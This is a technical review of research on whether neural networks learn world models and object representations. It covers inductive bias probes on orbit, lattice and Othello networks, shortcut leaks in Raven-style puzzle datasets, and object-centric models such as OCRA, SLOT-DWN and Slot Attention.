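$$\text{D-IB} = 1 - \mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{1}(\hat{m}_D(X_i), \hat{m}_D(X_j)) \,\big|\, \phi(X_i) \neq \phi(X_j)\big]$$

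For example, suppose a counter starts on the first of two squares, and the network sees only its moves. The state is the counter's current square. "Stay" and "right, left" end on square 1, while "right" and "stay, right" end on square 2. Each synthetic dataset gives each square a label of 0 or 1, so there are four possible labellings. Now suppose the network ignores the square and learns only whether the counter has ever moved right. It would make these predictions:

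| Labels of squares 1 and 2 | "stay" (square 1) | "right, left" (square 1) | "right" (square 2) | "stay, right" (square 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 and 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 and 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The predictions for the two inputs on square 1 agree in two of the four rows, and those for the two inputs on square 2 agree in all four. R-IB is therefore 6/8, or 0.75. The four pairs of inputs on different squares give 16 comparisons, and the predictions agree in 12. D-IB is 1 − 12/16, or 0.25.

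A network that tracked the square perfectly would have an R-IB of 1 and a D-IB of 0.5, because the two squares receive the same label half the time. Vafa and colleagues rescale the scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. Both scores are necessary because a network that always outputs 0 has a perfect R-IB, and one that outputs random labels has a D-IB as high as the perfect network's.

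For orbits, the outputs are continuous, so the probe measures how close two predictions are:

$$\hat{I}(x_i, x_j) = -\,\mathbb{E}_D\big[(\hat{m}_D(x_i) - \hat{m}_D(x_j))^2\big]$$

Vafa and colleagues compared this with the same quantity for an oracle fitted to the true state. They fine-tuned the orbit network on 100 datasets of 100 examples each, whose outputs were linear functions of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. The fine-tuned network often made similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for similar ones.

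### Lattices and Othello

Vafa and colleagues call a row of squares like the one in the example a lattice. They trained five kinds of network to predict moves on lattices of two to five squares. The scores were high on the smallest lattices and fell as the number of squares grew. Even with five squares, training on moves raised R-IB for every kind of network. It rose from 0.268 to 0.483 for the transformer and from 0.456 to 0.782 for the LSTM, an older design that reads a sequence one step at a time and carries a fixed-size memory.

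They also trained the five kinds of network on 20 million Othello games. The networks' top predictions were legal moves at least 99% of the time. The table compares networks trained on these games with networks that started from random weights. The last column gives the results of a transfer test, in which the network learns to output which player has more discs.

| Network | R-IB, untrained → trained | D-IB, untrained → trained | Accuracy on "who has more discs", untrained → trained |
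|---|---|---|---|
| RNN | 0.228 → 0.632 | 0.990 → 0.797 | 75.5% → 79.2% |
| LSTM | 0.438 → 0.563 | 0.681 → 0.610 | 78.6% → 90.1% |
| Transformer | 0.708 → 0.703 | 0.843 → 0.624 | 75.4% → 95.6% |
| Mamba | 0.303 → 0.682 | 0.929 → 0.728 | 81.6% → 93.7% |
| Mamba-2 | 0.468 → 0.653 | 0.896 → 0.694 | 82.1% → 97.0% |

Learning Othello lowered the transformer's D-IB but left its R-IB unchanged. This is consistent with the success of linear probes on Othello-GPT, because the activations can contain the board along with much else about the game, and fine-tuning on 100 examples can use any of that information. The synthetic tasks are also odd, since they give each board an arbitrary label, and the inputs were 210 ten-move openings and their shorter beginnings.

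Vafa and colleagues suggest that the networks group boards by their legal next moves, which is all that predicting moves requires. When they fine-tuned a Mamba network to output the whole board, it often got some discs wrong but still produced a board with exactly the right legal moves. They also calculated D-IB separately for pairs of different boards that share the same legal moves and pairs that don't. The transformer scored 0.458 on pairs with the same legal moves and 0.625 on the others, so it was more likely to confuse boards that permit the same moves. The other four networks showed the same pattern, as did all five on the lattice. The comparison doesn't include untrained networks, so part of the gap could come from boards with the same legal moves also having similar histories.

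### Probe scores and transfer

If the inductive bias probe measures what matters for new tasks, networks with better scores should transfer better, and Vafa and colleagues report that they do. They combined the scores into one ratio, R-IB/(1 − D-IB), and compared it with performance on three tasks: which player has more discs, whether black has more discs in the top or bottom half, and which player has more discs along the edges. They report correlations between 0.46 and 0.97, but describe them as unsigned (without a plus or minus sign).

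The correlation between the ratio and accuracy on the edge task, calculated from the published scores of all ten networks, is −0.96. Higher ratios went with worse transfer, the opposite of what was expected. Most of this correlation comes from the untrained RNN, whose nearly random predictions gave it a D-IB of 0.990 and a ratio of about 23, while the other networks' ratios were between 1.4 and 4.5. Without the untrained RNN, the correlation is still −0.43. These results don't support using the ratio to predict transfer.

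The transfer results favour the networks more than the probe does. On all three tasks, every kind of network was more accurate when it had first been trained on moves than when it started from random weights. This is good evidence that predicting moves teaches a network something reusable about the board. It is weaker evidence about learning from few examples, because a transformer that started from random weights reached 96.7% on the edge task, which suggests that the fine-tuning data were plentiful.

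### Three changes to the orbit network

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) argue that design choices explain why the orbit network didn't learn Newton's law, and they changed three of those choices.

The first is how the network receives positions. In the original design, each of the 7,000 bins starts as a random vector, so the network has to learn from data which bins are neighbours. Liu and colleagues fitted a linear probe to these vectors in the released network and recovered the coordinates with an $R^2$ of only about 0.86. In a smaller experiment with sine waves, the error depended on the number of training tokens $D$ and the number of bins $V$:

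$$1 - R^2 \approx 0.52\, D^{-1.15}\, V^{1.33}$$

By this formula, doubling the number of bins requires about 2.2 times as much data for an equally good map. Liu and colleagues call the poor map a "deal breaker", because a network can't calculate force without distance. But they measured only the input vectors. The network predicts positions very accurately, so its later layers must make up for much of what the input vectors lack.

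Continuous coordinates avoid the problem because they represent nearby positions with nearby numbers. But with them, small errors build up as the network feeds its own predictions back in, until the predicted planet falls into the sun or flies away. Liu and colleagues fixed this by adding random noise to the earlier positions during training, which taught the network to correct for errors. With the right amount of noise, continuous coordinates beat bins at every data size the team tried. Without noise, continuous coordinates could do worse than bins on large datasets, which may be why Vafa and colleagues had found that bins worked better.

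The third change is how many past positions the network can see. For a short time step $\Delta t$, Newton's laws give the next position from the last two:

$$\mathbf{r}_{t+1} \approx 2\mathbf{r}_t - \mathbf{r}_{t-1} - (\Delta t)^2\, \frac{GM}{\|\mathbf{r}_t\|^3}\,\mathbf{r}_t$$

The first two terms continue in a straight line, and the last is the bend that gravity causes. A network that sees only two positions has to calculate something like this bend. A network that sees 100 can instead work out the ellipse and continue along it. Liu and colleagues trained both and used linear probes to look for each set of variables:

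| Variables | $R^2$ with 2 positions | $R^2$ with 100 positions |
|---|---|---|
| Newtonian: size and components of the force | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| Keplerian: lengths of the ellipse's axes, and a vector giving its orientation and elongation | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

Across the lengths in between, the force became steadily harder to read from the network and the ellipse easier. This is clear evidence that a design choice can change which variables are easy to read from a network, even when the training task stays the same.

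The result is weaker evidence that the short-context network discovered Newton's law. The equation above makes the force nearly a linear combination of the two input positions and the predicted next one. A probe could therefore recover the force largely from the network's input and output, which is close to the trivial case that Li, Viégas and Wattenberg's definition of a world model excludes. The approximation is poor for the tightest orbits, so this may not explain the whole score. The pull of the sun was also the same in every training example, whereas the star's mass varied in the original data. That mass can't be determined from two positions, so a context of two would not have been enough for the original task.

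Liu and colleagues also did not test whether the networks use the variables. Kantamneni, Liu and Tegmark had set a higher standard for a simpler system, a weight on a spring, in *How Do Transformers "Do" Physics?* (2024). They required a variable to be readable from the activations, to be encoded better in networks that predict better, and to pass two causal tests.

The network that saw 100 positions also predicted long stretches of orbit more accurately than the one that saw two. The main reason to prefer the force-based network is that it might do better in situations unlike its training data. Liu and colleagues speculate that it would, but they didn't test this.

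### Fine-tuning can damage what it measures

Poor fine-tuning results would show that the state is absent only if fine-tuning left the network's existing representations intact. Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, repeated the orbit experiment and found that it doesn't. They predicted forces on 50 test sets outside the training distribution in several ways:

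| Method | Correlation with true force | Average percentage error |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on the raw positions | 0.45 | 65.2% |
| Linear probe on the frozen network | 0.91 | 24.5% |
| Fine-tuning the last layer only | 0.65 | 45.3% |
| Fine-tuning the whole network | 0.05 | 81.5% |

Fine-tuning mostly changed the deeper layers, where speed and distance became harder to read while mass stayed as easy to read as before. Internò and colleagues attribute this to the narrow fine-tuning data, in which every star had the same mass.

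The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the linear probe learned from data resembling the network's varied original training set. Some of the gap between 0.91 and 0.05 may come from that difference in data rather than from fine-tuning itself. The claim that the frozen network contains Newton's law is also too strong. The best formula for the probe's output was $0.1/r^2$ plus a leftover sine term, and in a simpler candidate, $1/(1/r + 1.16)$, the force grows with distance.

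The frozen network beats a probe on the raw positions by a wide margin, but the table has no untrained network for comparison. That comparison matters because *Correcting a learned physical invariant improves world-model rollouts* (2026) reports that four of six untrained networks passed a threshold its authors had previously used to decide whether a physical variable was present. Also, nobody edited the force in the activations to see whether the predicted path changed.

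Even so, the result undermines the inference that a network doesn't represent the state if it fine-tunes poorly. The inductive bias probe is best read as measuring a network together with a fine-tuning procedure. That is still useful, since people often adapt networks to new tasks by fine-tuning them.

### Is prediction the limit?

The original claim was narrower than the debate about it. In MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* (2025), Vafa says the team asked whether AI had moved from predictions to world models "so far", not whether it could.

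In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) give a theoretical reason to think that prediction alone isn't enough. A transformer can look up any earlier token, so nothing forces it to compress the past. They add a second training task, in which a small network predicts the transformer's next final-layer activations from its current ones and the next token. They prove that if both tasks succeed perfectly, the activations summarise everything in the past that bears on future tokens. But even such a summary could omit a planet's mass, because the mass hardly affects where the planet goes.

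*Where Structure Enters a World Model* (Christou, Kar and colleagues, 2026) tests most directly whether better design fixes the force problem. Its new design keeps next-token prediction, but gives positions relative to the star and adds a training task of predicting how the activations for each body change as it moves. Both designs were then fine-tuned on 25 force labels per orbit and scored on how well the predicted force directions matched the true ones, where 1 is perfect and 0 means no relation. The new design averaged 0.544, against 0.337 for the plain one. Without further fine-tuning, it also did better on more elongated orbits, 0.508 against 0.308. Design therefore explains part of the original failure, but how much is uncertain, because each design was trained only once and the new one didn't consistently improve predictions of the force's size.

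Another of the paper's networks had learned to output the force during its original training. After the same fine-tuning, it scored 0.280, lower than the plain design. If that earlier training worked, fine-tuning went badly even though the activations represented the force.

Christou and colleagues also tested object structure against a matched control. They added a component that computes a proposed next move for each body from its distance to the other bodies and their relative motion. Across rotated versions of the test systems, its average squared error was 0.113 AU², compared with 0.241 AU² for a general-purpose component of almost the same size, and it did better in four of five training runs. All the training systems had one planet. On systems with four planets, which also had different masses, the network's error was about 50,000 AU² with the object-based component and 104 AU² without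 it. Repeating each planet's last position gave an error of 97 AU².

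## Visual pattern puzzles: object-based models and answers leaked by the dataset

The Othello and Sudoku networks, and most of the orbit networks, had to learn any object representations during training. For visual pattern puzzles, several teams have instead built networks that split a picture into objects, and compared them with networks that don't.

The puzzles imitate Raven's Progressive Matrices, an intelligence test introduced in 1936. Each puzzle is a 3×3 grid of panels with the bottom-right panel missing, and the solver picks the panel that completes the pattern, usually from eight options. For example, if the number of shapes rises by one from panel to panel in the first two rows, the correct option continues that pattern in the third. With eight options, random guessing is 12.5% accurate.

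### Holding rules out of training

Neural networks need far more puzzles than Raven drew by hand, so Barrett, Hill and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring abstract reasoning in neural networks*, wrote a program to generate a dataset called Procedurally Generated Matrices (PGM). The program starts from one to four triples $[r, o, a]$, each applying a relation $r$ to an attribute $a$ of one type of object $o$. The objects are shapes or lines, and the attributes are size, type, colour, position and number. For example, [XOR, shape, position] means that the third panel has a shape in a given place if exactly one of the first two panels does.

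Because the program chooses the triples, Barrett and colleagues could control which ones appeared in the training puzzles. They made eight versions of the dataset, called regimes, each with 1.2 million training puzzles. The best of their networks, the Wild Relation Network (WReN), turns each panel into one vector, processes every pair of panels and gives each option a score. It does not represent the objects within a panel separately.

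| Regime | What is new in the test | Accuracy on puzzles like the training ones | Test accuracy | Test accuracy after also learning to name the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | Nothing | 63.0% | 62.6% | 76.9% |
| Interpolation | Colours and sizes between the training values | 79.0% | 64.4% | 67.4% |
| Held-out attribute pairs | Two familiar attributes governed by rules together | 46.7% | 27.2% | 51.7% |
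| Held-out pairs of triples | Two familiar triples together | 63.9% | 41.9% | 56.3% |
| Held-out triples | A new pairing of relation, object and attribute | 63.4% | 19.0% | 20.1% |
| Held-out line type | Rules about the type of line | 59.5% | 14.4% | 16.4% |
| Held-out shape colour | Rules about the colour of shapes | 59.1% | 12.5% | 13.0% |
| Extrapolation | Colours and sizes from the upper half of the range, after training on the lower half | 69.3% | 17.2% | 15.5% |

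The network could partly combine familiar rules in new ways, but it was close to guessing when a rule applied to an attribute that no training rule had governed. Barrett and colleagues point out that a person who can apply XOR to the colour of lines could almost certainly apply it to the colour of shapes. Even the 19.0% score on held-out triples may overstate how well the network handles unfamiliar rules. Shang, Kreiman and Sompolinsky (2025) note in *Unraveling the Geometry of Visual Relational Reasoning* that those test puzzles can combine an unfamiliar rule with familiar ones, and the familiar rules may be enough to eliminate some options.

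The last column of the table shows results for a network also trained to predict which relations, objects and attributes each puzzle relied on, which forces these concepts to be readable from the network. This training helped a lot with new pairs of familiar rules but hardly at all with new attributes. In the extrapolation regime, it raised accuracy on puzzles like the training ones from 69.3% to 93.6%, while test accuracy fell slightly. Although the concepts here are rules rather than objects, this is a clear case in which making concepts more readable didn't produce extrapolation.

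The 2018 scores on ordinary PGM puzzles are long out of date. By 2020 Rel-Base, a convolutional network introduced in *A Closer Look at Generalisation in RAVEN* (Spratley, Ehinger and Miller), had reached 85.5% in the neutral regime but only 22.1% on extrapolation. *Johnny* (2025) reports remarkable progress on interpolation but describes the harder regimes as an open challenge for models that learn without extra labels. *Object-Centric Differentiable Logic Networks for Abstract Visual Reasoning* (Eren, Ezquerro and Özdenizci, November 2026) still describes the same pattern, with models near the ceiling on familiar puzzles and near chance on extrapolation and held-out attributes.

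Networks can sometimes handle new rules, though. Shang and colleagues trained networks on 35 rules and tested them on five others, each a new combination of a relation and an attribute seen in training. The network had to decide which of two rows followed the same rule as an example row. The best network, which applies one shared relation module to different attributes, was wrong on 26.8% of questions. People recruited online, who had no training on the rules, were wrong on 27.0% of the same questions. Guessing would be wrong half the time, so neither did very well.

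### Finding the answer without the puzzle

RAVEN is a smaller dataset than PGM, but its puzzles are more complicated. It has 42,000 training puzzles with an average of 6.29 rules each, compared with 1.37 in PGM (Małkiński and Mańdziuk, 2022, *Deep Learning Methods for Abstract Visual Reasoning*). The panels come in seven layouts, such as one shape in the centre, two shapes side by side, or a 3×3 grid of shapes.

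RAVEN's creators made each wrong option by changing one attribute of the right answer. This keeps the wrong options plausible, but it also leaks the answer. Here is a small answer set made in the same way:

| Option | Shape | Colour | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | triangle | grey | large |
| B | square | grey | large |
| C | triangle | black | large |
| D | triangle | grey | small |

In a simplified RAVEN puzzle with four answer options, three are triangles, three are grey and three are large. Only option A is a large grey triangle, so it must be the answer, whatever the puzzle was. Spratley and colleagues found that people can also find the answer this way in RAVEN's full sets of eight options. They then trained a network on the options alone, without the puzzle's eight panels, and it got more than 90% right. People who could see the whole puzzle averaged 84.4%.

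The shortcut also works under some changes of distribution. RAVEN uses the same method to generate answer sets for all seven layouts, and Spratley and colleagues found that a network could learn the shortcut on one layout and use it on another. Good accuracy on an unfamiliar layout was therefore no evidence that a network had reasoned about the puzzle. PGM's answer options leak much less. A network that received only the options scored 22.4% in the neutral regime and between 11.6% and 18.4% in the others.

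Researchers can close the leak by changing either the networks or the answer sets. Spratley and colleagues changed the networks to score each option without reference to the others, which stops them from counting which values are most common. I-RAVEN, a repaired dataset, instead builds each answer set by repeatedly copying the existing options with one attribute changed. It might start with a large grey triangle, add a large grey square, then copy both in black. The four options then contain two triangles and two squares, two grey shapes and two black ones, so counting doesn't reveal the answer. Copying all four at a different size gives eight options.

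Małkiński and Mańdziuk report that a network without access to the puzzle scores 12.5% on I-RAVEN, the same as guessing. On RAVEN-FAIR, another repaired version, it scores 17.2%, so a small leak remains. *Advancing Generalization Across a Variety of Abstract Visual Reasoning Tasks* (2025) describes A-I-RAVEN, which adds ten regimes like PGM's to the repaired puzzles. In these regimes, the test pairs rules with attributes in ways that training didn't.

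### New positions and new numbers of objects

With the leak closed, Spratley and colleagues could test whether separating objects helps. Their object-based network, Rel-AIR, first splits each panel into objects using an existing method, Attend-Infer-Repeat (AIR). AIR learns without labels to redraw a picture one object at a time, recording each object's position and scale separately from its appearance. Rel-AIR encodes each object, combines the code with the object's position and scale, and merges the objects into a vector for the panel. It then compares the panels as Rel-Base does, but Rel-Base encodes each panel as a whole. A third network, a small ResNet (a common type of image classifier), processes the eight puzzle panels and one option together.

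The team trained each network on one layout and tested it on another. The table gives accuracy on the training layout before each arrow and accuracy on the new layout after it.

| Training layout → test layout | ResNet | Rel-Base | Rel-AIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side by side → one above the other | 27.8% → 3.7% | 90.1% → 32.7% | 98.1% → 66.8% |
| One above the other → side by side | 26.4% → 3.0% | 90.2% → 22.6% | 94.8% → 60.8% |
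| 2×2 grid → 3×3 grid | 26.3% → 14.0% | 60.2% → 41.6% | 88.2% → 67.0% |
| 3×3 grid → 2×2 grid | 33.8% → 14.4% | 68.2% → 34.0% | 82.5% → 61.9% |

Rel-AIR had the highest accuracy on every new layout. When objects moved to new positions, it lost about half as much accuracy as Rel-Base. But it lost slightly more than Rel-Base (21 points against 19) when the grid grew from four places to nine, so it scored higher there only because it was more accurate on the original puzzles.

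Rel-Base is also an imperfect control because AIR trained on unlabelled panels from the test layouts, which gave Rel-AIR some experience of them that Rel-Base lacked. For all three networks, the team decided when to stop training by checking accuracy on the new layout, so the scores are biased somewhat upward.

When Rel-AIR was not given object positions, it scored about 43% on both two-object layouts, whichever one it had trained on. This is as expected, since without positions a triangle beside a square is the same input as a triangle above a square. It still did better than Rel-Base on new layouts, so a list of objects helped even without positions, but Rel-AIR needed the positions as well to score above 60%.

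The benefit also depends on whether AIR finds the right objects. In panels where a large shape surrounds a grid of small ones, AIR encoded the whole grid as a single object. After training on all seven layouts, Rel-AIR scored 85.3% on this one, barely more than Rel-Base's 83.8%.

### Comparing objects without describing them

A network given a list of objects can still learn rules about the particular objects in its training set. If every "same" pair in training consists of stars or hearts, the network could memorise stars and hearts. Webb, Mondal and Cohen designed a network called OCRA to make this harder (*Systematic Visual Reasoning through Object-Centric Relational Abstraction*, 2023).

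OCRA first encodes the image as slots, one for each object, and splits each slot into a vector $z$ for appearance and a vector $m$ for position. For every pair of objects $k$ and $k'$, it computes

$$r_{kk'} = (z_k W_z \cdot z_{k'} W_z)\,W_r + m_k W_m + m_{k'} W_m$$

where the $W$ terms are learned weights. The dot product in brackets is a single number that measures how well the two appearances match, and $W_z$ determines which features count. A transformer then works out the answer from these pair vectors. It receives information about where two objects are and how alike they are, but not about what they look like. Webb and colleagues call such a restriction a relational bottleneck.

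They tested OCRA on four tasks with 100 small symbols:

- Same/different: decide whether two symbols are the same.
- Relational match-to-sample: given a pair of symbols, choose the other pair that is related in the same way (both same or both different).
- Distribution of three: find the symbol missing from the second row when both rows contain the same three.
- Identity rules: complete a second row so that it follows the pattern of the first, such as ABA.

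In the hardest version, the training puzzles use only five of the symbols and the test puzzles use the other 95. OCRA scored 88.0%, 85.3%, 86.4% and 92.8% on the four tasks. Its slots came from earlier training on random displays of symbols. The team had removed all 100 puzzle symbols, and anything that looked much like them, from those displays. The result is therefore good evidence of generalisation to new objects, although OCRA needed training on a wide range of other symbols first.

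Webb and colleagues also made a version with rendered solids. Models train on small and medium rubber cubes in four colours and are tested on large metal spheres and cylinders in four other colours, so a colour shortcut like "it is red" would fail. OCRA beat the strongest earlier model, GAMR, which moves its attention around an image and stores what it finds in memory.

### Unfamiliar drawings and relations between relations

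Puebla and Bowers (2024), in *Visual Reasoning in Object-Centric Deep Neural Networks*, tested OCRA and five other models on a broader set of shifts. They trained each model on outlines of irregular shapes and tested it with the same rule on 13 other kinds of drawing, such as filled shapes, arrows, rectangles and pairs of joined circles. The four tasks were same/different, relational match-to-sample, match-to-sample and second-order same/different. In match-to-sample, the model picks which of two shapes matches a third. In second-order same/different, it decides whether two pairs show the same relation. Guessing gives 50% on all four tasks. The table shows average accuracy on the 13 unfamiliar kinds of drawing.

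| Model | Match-to-sample | Same/different | Second-order same/different | Relational match-to-sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (baseline) | 65.1% | 68.9% | 66.3% | 62.6% |
| OCRA | 83.4% | 73.9% | 65.4% | 62.5% |
| GAMR | 81.2% | 79.8% | 72.3% | 69.2% |
| Slots with a simple relation network | 81.7% | 67.2% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Recurrent attention model | 86.4% | 75.9% | 60.7% | 55.5% |
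| Recurrent vision transformer | 81.7% | 67.5% | 49.8% | 50.0% |
| CLIP vision transformer | 72.2% | 72.7% | 71.8% | 70.7% |

All six models beat the baseline on match-to-sample, but only GAMR and the CLIP model beat it on the tasks that require comparing one relation with another. CLIP is a large model trained on captioned pictures. It wasn't designed to separate objects, so its success is not evidence for object structure.

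Puebla and Bowers also mapped which parts of each image influenced the answer. Most of the object-centric models relied mainly on the objects, even with many unfamiliar drawings, while the baseline used the whole image. This is weaker evidence than a probe would give, because it shows that the objects' pixels mattered but not that the model represented each object separately and accurately.

Some of the low scores reflect a failure to learn the tasks rather than to generalise. The recurrent vision transformer and the simple slot model were at chance on the two hardest tasks even with familiar drawings. The baseline scored 99.0% and 93.3% on the same drawings, possibly helped by its earlier training on about a million photographs.

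Puebla and Bowers say their results directly contradict the claim that OCRA represents abstract relations. That conclusion seems too strong. OCRA's slots were trained only on drawings from a standard set of visual puzzles, and the test drawings often differed in small details, such as which corner joins two squares. If the slots don't encode such a detail, even an abstract comparison step can't detect it. The results do show that OCRA as a whole generalises much less widely than the tests with 95 new symbols suggested. GAMR, trained on nine kinds of drawing, also lost accuracy on four others.

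Puebla and Bowers made a more decisive criticism of OCRA's predecessor, the Emergent Symbol Binding Network. This model had generalised almost perfectly to new symbols, which it received as separate centred images. They found that it learned same/different easily with centred shapes but couldn't learn it at all when the shapes' positions varied. When they gave the trained network two identical images of random noise, its probability for "same" was almost 1. Inverting a single pixel in one image reduced this to almost 0. The network was comparing whole images pixel by pixel, which worked because two copies of a centred symbol are identical images. Webb and colleagues had randomly shifted each symbol by a few pixels in their tests of OCRA, so OCRA couldn't use this shortcut.

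### A network of lookup tables

Eren and colleagues took the idea of a relational bottleneck further with a network called SLOT-DWN. It starts with slots like OCRA's, discards the empty ones and sorts the rest by position. It then turns each slot into a string of bits, each recording whether one number in the slot exceeds a threshold. The remaining steps use small lookup tables learned in training, with no multiplication.

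The first set of tables compares objects in pairs. Each table receives one bit from one object and the corresponding bit from the other, and the same tables are used for every pair. If two objects have the codes 1011 and 1001, and each table outputs 1 when its two bits agree, the result is 1101. Any two identical objects give 1111, even if their code never occurred in training, so later tables can learn a rule for "same" that doesn't depend on any particular object.

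Eren and colleagues attribute the network's ability to generalise to a layer that encodes how two objects differ rather than what they are. The wiring encourages this encoding but doesn't guarantee it. A table with two input bits can hold any of 16 functions, including one that copies the first bit and ignores the second, so some information about the objects can still get through.

SLOT-DWN did well with very few training objects. When the training set for same/different contained only two symbols, it scored 85.3% on the other 98, and OCRA scored 66.5%. With four symbols on the distribution-of-three task, SLOT-DWN scored 72.1% and OCRA 65.6%. When Eren and colleagues then removed reordered versions of the same symbols from the training set, SLOT-DWN fell to 57.9% and OCRA to 27.4%.

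The advantage disappeared on puzzles more like Raven's. Each panel held one object, and one, two or three rules governed its shape, size, shade or rotation. The models trained on simple geometric shapes and were tested on both those and unseen shapes, such as stars and card suits. They included the Slot Abstractor from *Slot Abstractors* (Mondal, Cohen and Webb, 2024), which extends OCRA to several rules at once and to scenes with more than 100 objects, and DeepIQ, an older model without slots that has a separate small network for each attribute. Each table cell gives accuracy on familiar shapes, then on unseen ones.

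| Model | One rule | Two rules | Three rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepIQ | 73.3% → 70.2% | 74.1% → 71.9% | 76.0% → 73.2% |
| GAMR | 83.7% → 79.0% | 76.3% → 65.7% | 74.8% → 66.1% |
| OCRA | 98.3% → 87.5% | 88.5% → 79.1% | 84.8% → 76.9% |
| Slot Abstractor | 99.5% → 92.3% | 92.1% → 80.0% | 88.3% → 78.3% |
| SLOT-DWN | 94.4% → 83.8% | 84.7% → 75.9% | 80.3% → 70.4% |

SLOT-DWN lost an average of 9.8 points on unseen shapes, the same as the Slot Abstractor and slightly more than OCRA's 9.4. A model with a layer designed to ignore what objects are should have lost less. The two models without slots lost less on average (8.0 points for GAMR and 2.7 for DeepIQ), though they started from lower scores. With three rules, DeepIQ scored higher than SLOT-DWN on unseen shapes. OCRA did better than expected, since Mondal and colleagues had described it as unable to handle more than one rule.

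Eren and colleagues trained linear probes to tell from the slots' bit codes which attribute a puzzle's rule governed, and ran them on both familiar and unseen shapes. The probes recognised rules about size and shade almost perfectly with either set. For rules about shape, their accuracy fell from 57.0% on familiar shapes to 44.7% on unseen ones, and for rules about rotation it fell from 64.8% to 40.1%. Part of the trouble therefore seems to begin in how the slots encode unfamiliar shapes, before any comparison takes place.

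Other probes tested for the direction in which a rule runs, such as along rows or down columns. On unseen shapes, they scored 72.4% on the comparison layer when its tables were trained and 70.4% when the tables held random values, so most of that layer's contribution here comes from its wiring. Training mattered more in the next layer, where the probes scored 80.3% with trained tables and 65.8% with random ones.

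### Objects or comparisons?

OCRA and SLOT-DWN both separate objects and both restrict the network to comparing them, so their success could come from either. The tests with five training symbols and 95 new ones give the best chance of telling the two apart, because several models used the same slots with different reasoning steps:

| Model | Same/different | Relational match-to-sample | Distribution of three | Identity rules |
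|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (no slots) | 66.6% | 49.9% | 50.1% | 54.8% |
| GAMR (no slots) | 83.5% | 72.2% | 68.6% | 66.2% |
| GAMR's reasoning step on slots | 63.0% | 59.6% | 32.8% | 61.9% |
| Transformer on slots | 68.5% | 74.0% | 60.6% | 78.3% |
| OCRA | 88.0% | 85.3% | 86.4% | 92.8% |
| SLOT-DWN | 98.6% | 88.5% | 84.4% | 91.5% |

The cleanest comparison is between OCRA and the plain transformer, which receives the slots directly. They use the same slots and each have about 2.07 million weights, but OCRA scored 11 to 26 points higher. Webb and colleagues also tested a version of OCRA that kept the slots and pairs but replaced the dot product with a small network that could use each object's full appearance. Accuracy fell by 21.7 points on relational match-to-sample and 16.2 on identity rules, so restricting the model to comparisons clearly matters when training objects are this scarce.

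It is harder to tell how much the slots contribute. The plain transformer on slots beat ResNet-50 on all four tasks, but by only 1.9 points on same/different. The two networks also differ in much more than slots. GAMR did worse on every task when given slots instead of its own image features, possibly because slots come in a random order, which Webb and colleagues blame for the poor results of two other models.

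Both teams also removed the slots from their own networks. OCRA lost 28.7 points on relational match-to-sample but only 8.4 on identity rules when a 4×4 grid of image patches replaced its slots. Without its object-based encoder, SLOT-DWN lost 31.1 points on relational match-to-sample and 23.7 on distribution of three. These figures probably overstate the value of objects, because a network designed around slots may perform badly without them for other reasons. SLOT-DWN lost similar amounts on the same two tasks, 26.7 and 28.2 points, when it kept its slots but stopped sorting them.

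The two gains also can't be added together. When Eren and colleagues kept the slots but paired each object only with itself, SLOT-DWN lost 17.6 points on relational match-to-sample and 22.6 on distribution of three. Some of this loss overlaps with the loss from removing slots, because the network needs separate objects before it can compare them. Measuring the overlap would require training the same network without slots or comparisons between objects.

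The benefit of built-in comparison also shrinks quickly as training becomes more varied. With 15 training symbols instead of five, the plain transformer on slots scored 96.8% on relational match-to-sample (against OCRA's 94.4%), 95.8% on distribution of three (against 96.1%) and 97.2% on identity rules (against 96.7%). OCRA kept a clear lead only on same/different, with 96.5% against 87.5%. ResNet-50 still scored 74.8% on distribution of three, so the slot-based models kept their lead over it, including the plain transformer, which had learned to make the comparisons itself.

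## Questions about images with new combinations of object properties

The puzzle networks with slots differed in many other ways from the networks they were compared with, so their scores don't show clearly how much the slots contributed. Kapl, Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues (2026) made a cleaner comparison in *Are Object-Centric Representations Better At Compositional Generalization?* They converted the output of one pretrained vision model into slots, then trained some networks to answer questions about images using the original output and others using the slots. Every object in the test images had a combination of properties absent from the training images, like the blue cubes and red spheres in the block world. They also trained a network that received a list of each object's true properties, which guaranteed perfect object-level grounding.

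### How Slot Attention divides an image

The slots come from Slot Attention, a method that Locatello, Weissenborn and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Object-Centric Learning with Slot Attention*. A vision network first turns the image into a list of feature vectors, each describing one small region and its position. Slot Attention then shares out these regions among a fixed number of slots. Each slot starts as a random vector, and the method repeats four steps, usually for three rounds:

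1. It scores how well the features $x_i$ of each region match each slot $s_j$. Here $k$ and $q$ are learned linear maps into a space with $D$ dimensions:

$$M_{ij} = \frac{k(x_i) \cdot q(s_j)}{\sqrt{D}}$$

2. It applies a softmax over the slots, which turns each region's scores into shares that add up to 1:

$$a_{ij} = \frac{e^{M_{ij}}}{\sum_l e^{M_{il}}}$$

3. For each slot, it averages the features of all the regions, weighted by the slot's share of each.
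4. A small recurrent network combines this average with the slot's old value to produce its new value.

The softmax makes the slots compete for each region, because one slot's share can grow only if the others' shares shrink. If there are two slots and a region scores 2 with the first and 0 with the second, the first gets $e^2/(e^2+1)$, or 88%, of the region and the second gets 12%. Ordinary attention normalises over the regions instead, so several slots could represent the same object while none represented its neighbour. Each update makes a slot more similar to the regions where it had the largest share, which increases its share of them in the next round. Locatello and colleagues found that slots still mixed parts of several objects after the first round but had begun to specialise by the second. The process resembles k-means clustering, which groups points around moving centres, except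 that Slot Attention learns its similarity measure and update rule.

Training uses no object labels. A decoder turns each slot into a picture and a mask that marks where the picture should show, then combines the pictures into one. Training adjusts the weights until the combined picture matches the original image. On rendered scenes of up to six simple solids, the masks matched the true objects with a score of 98.8%, where 0 means a random grouping. With an ordinary feedforward layer in place of Slot Attention, the score was 60.4%.

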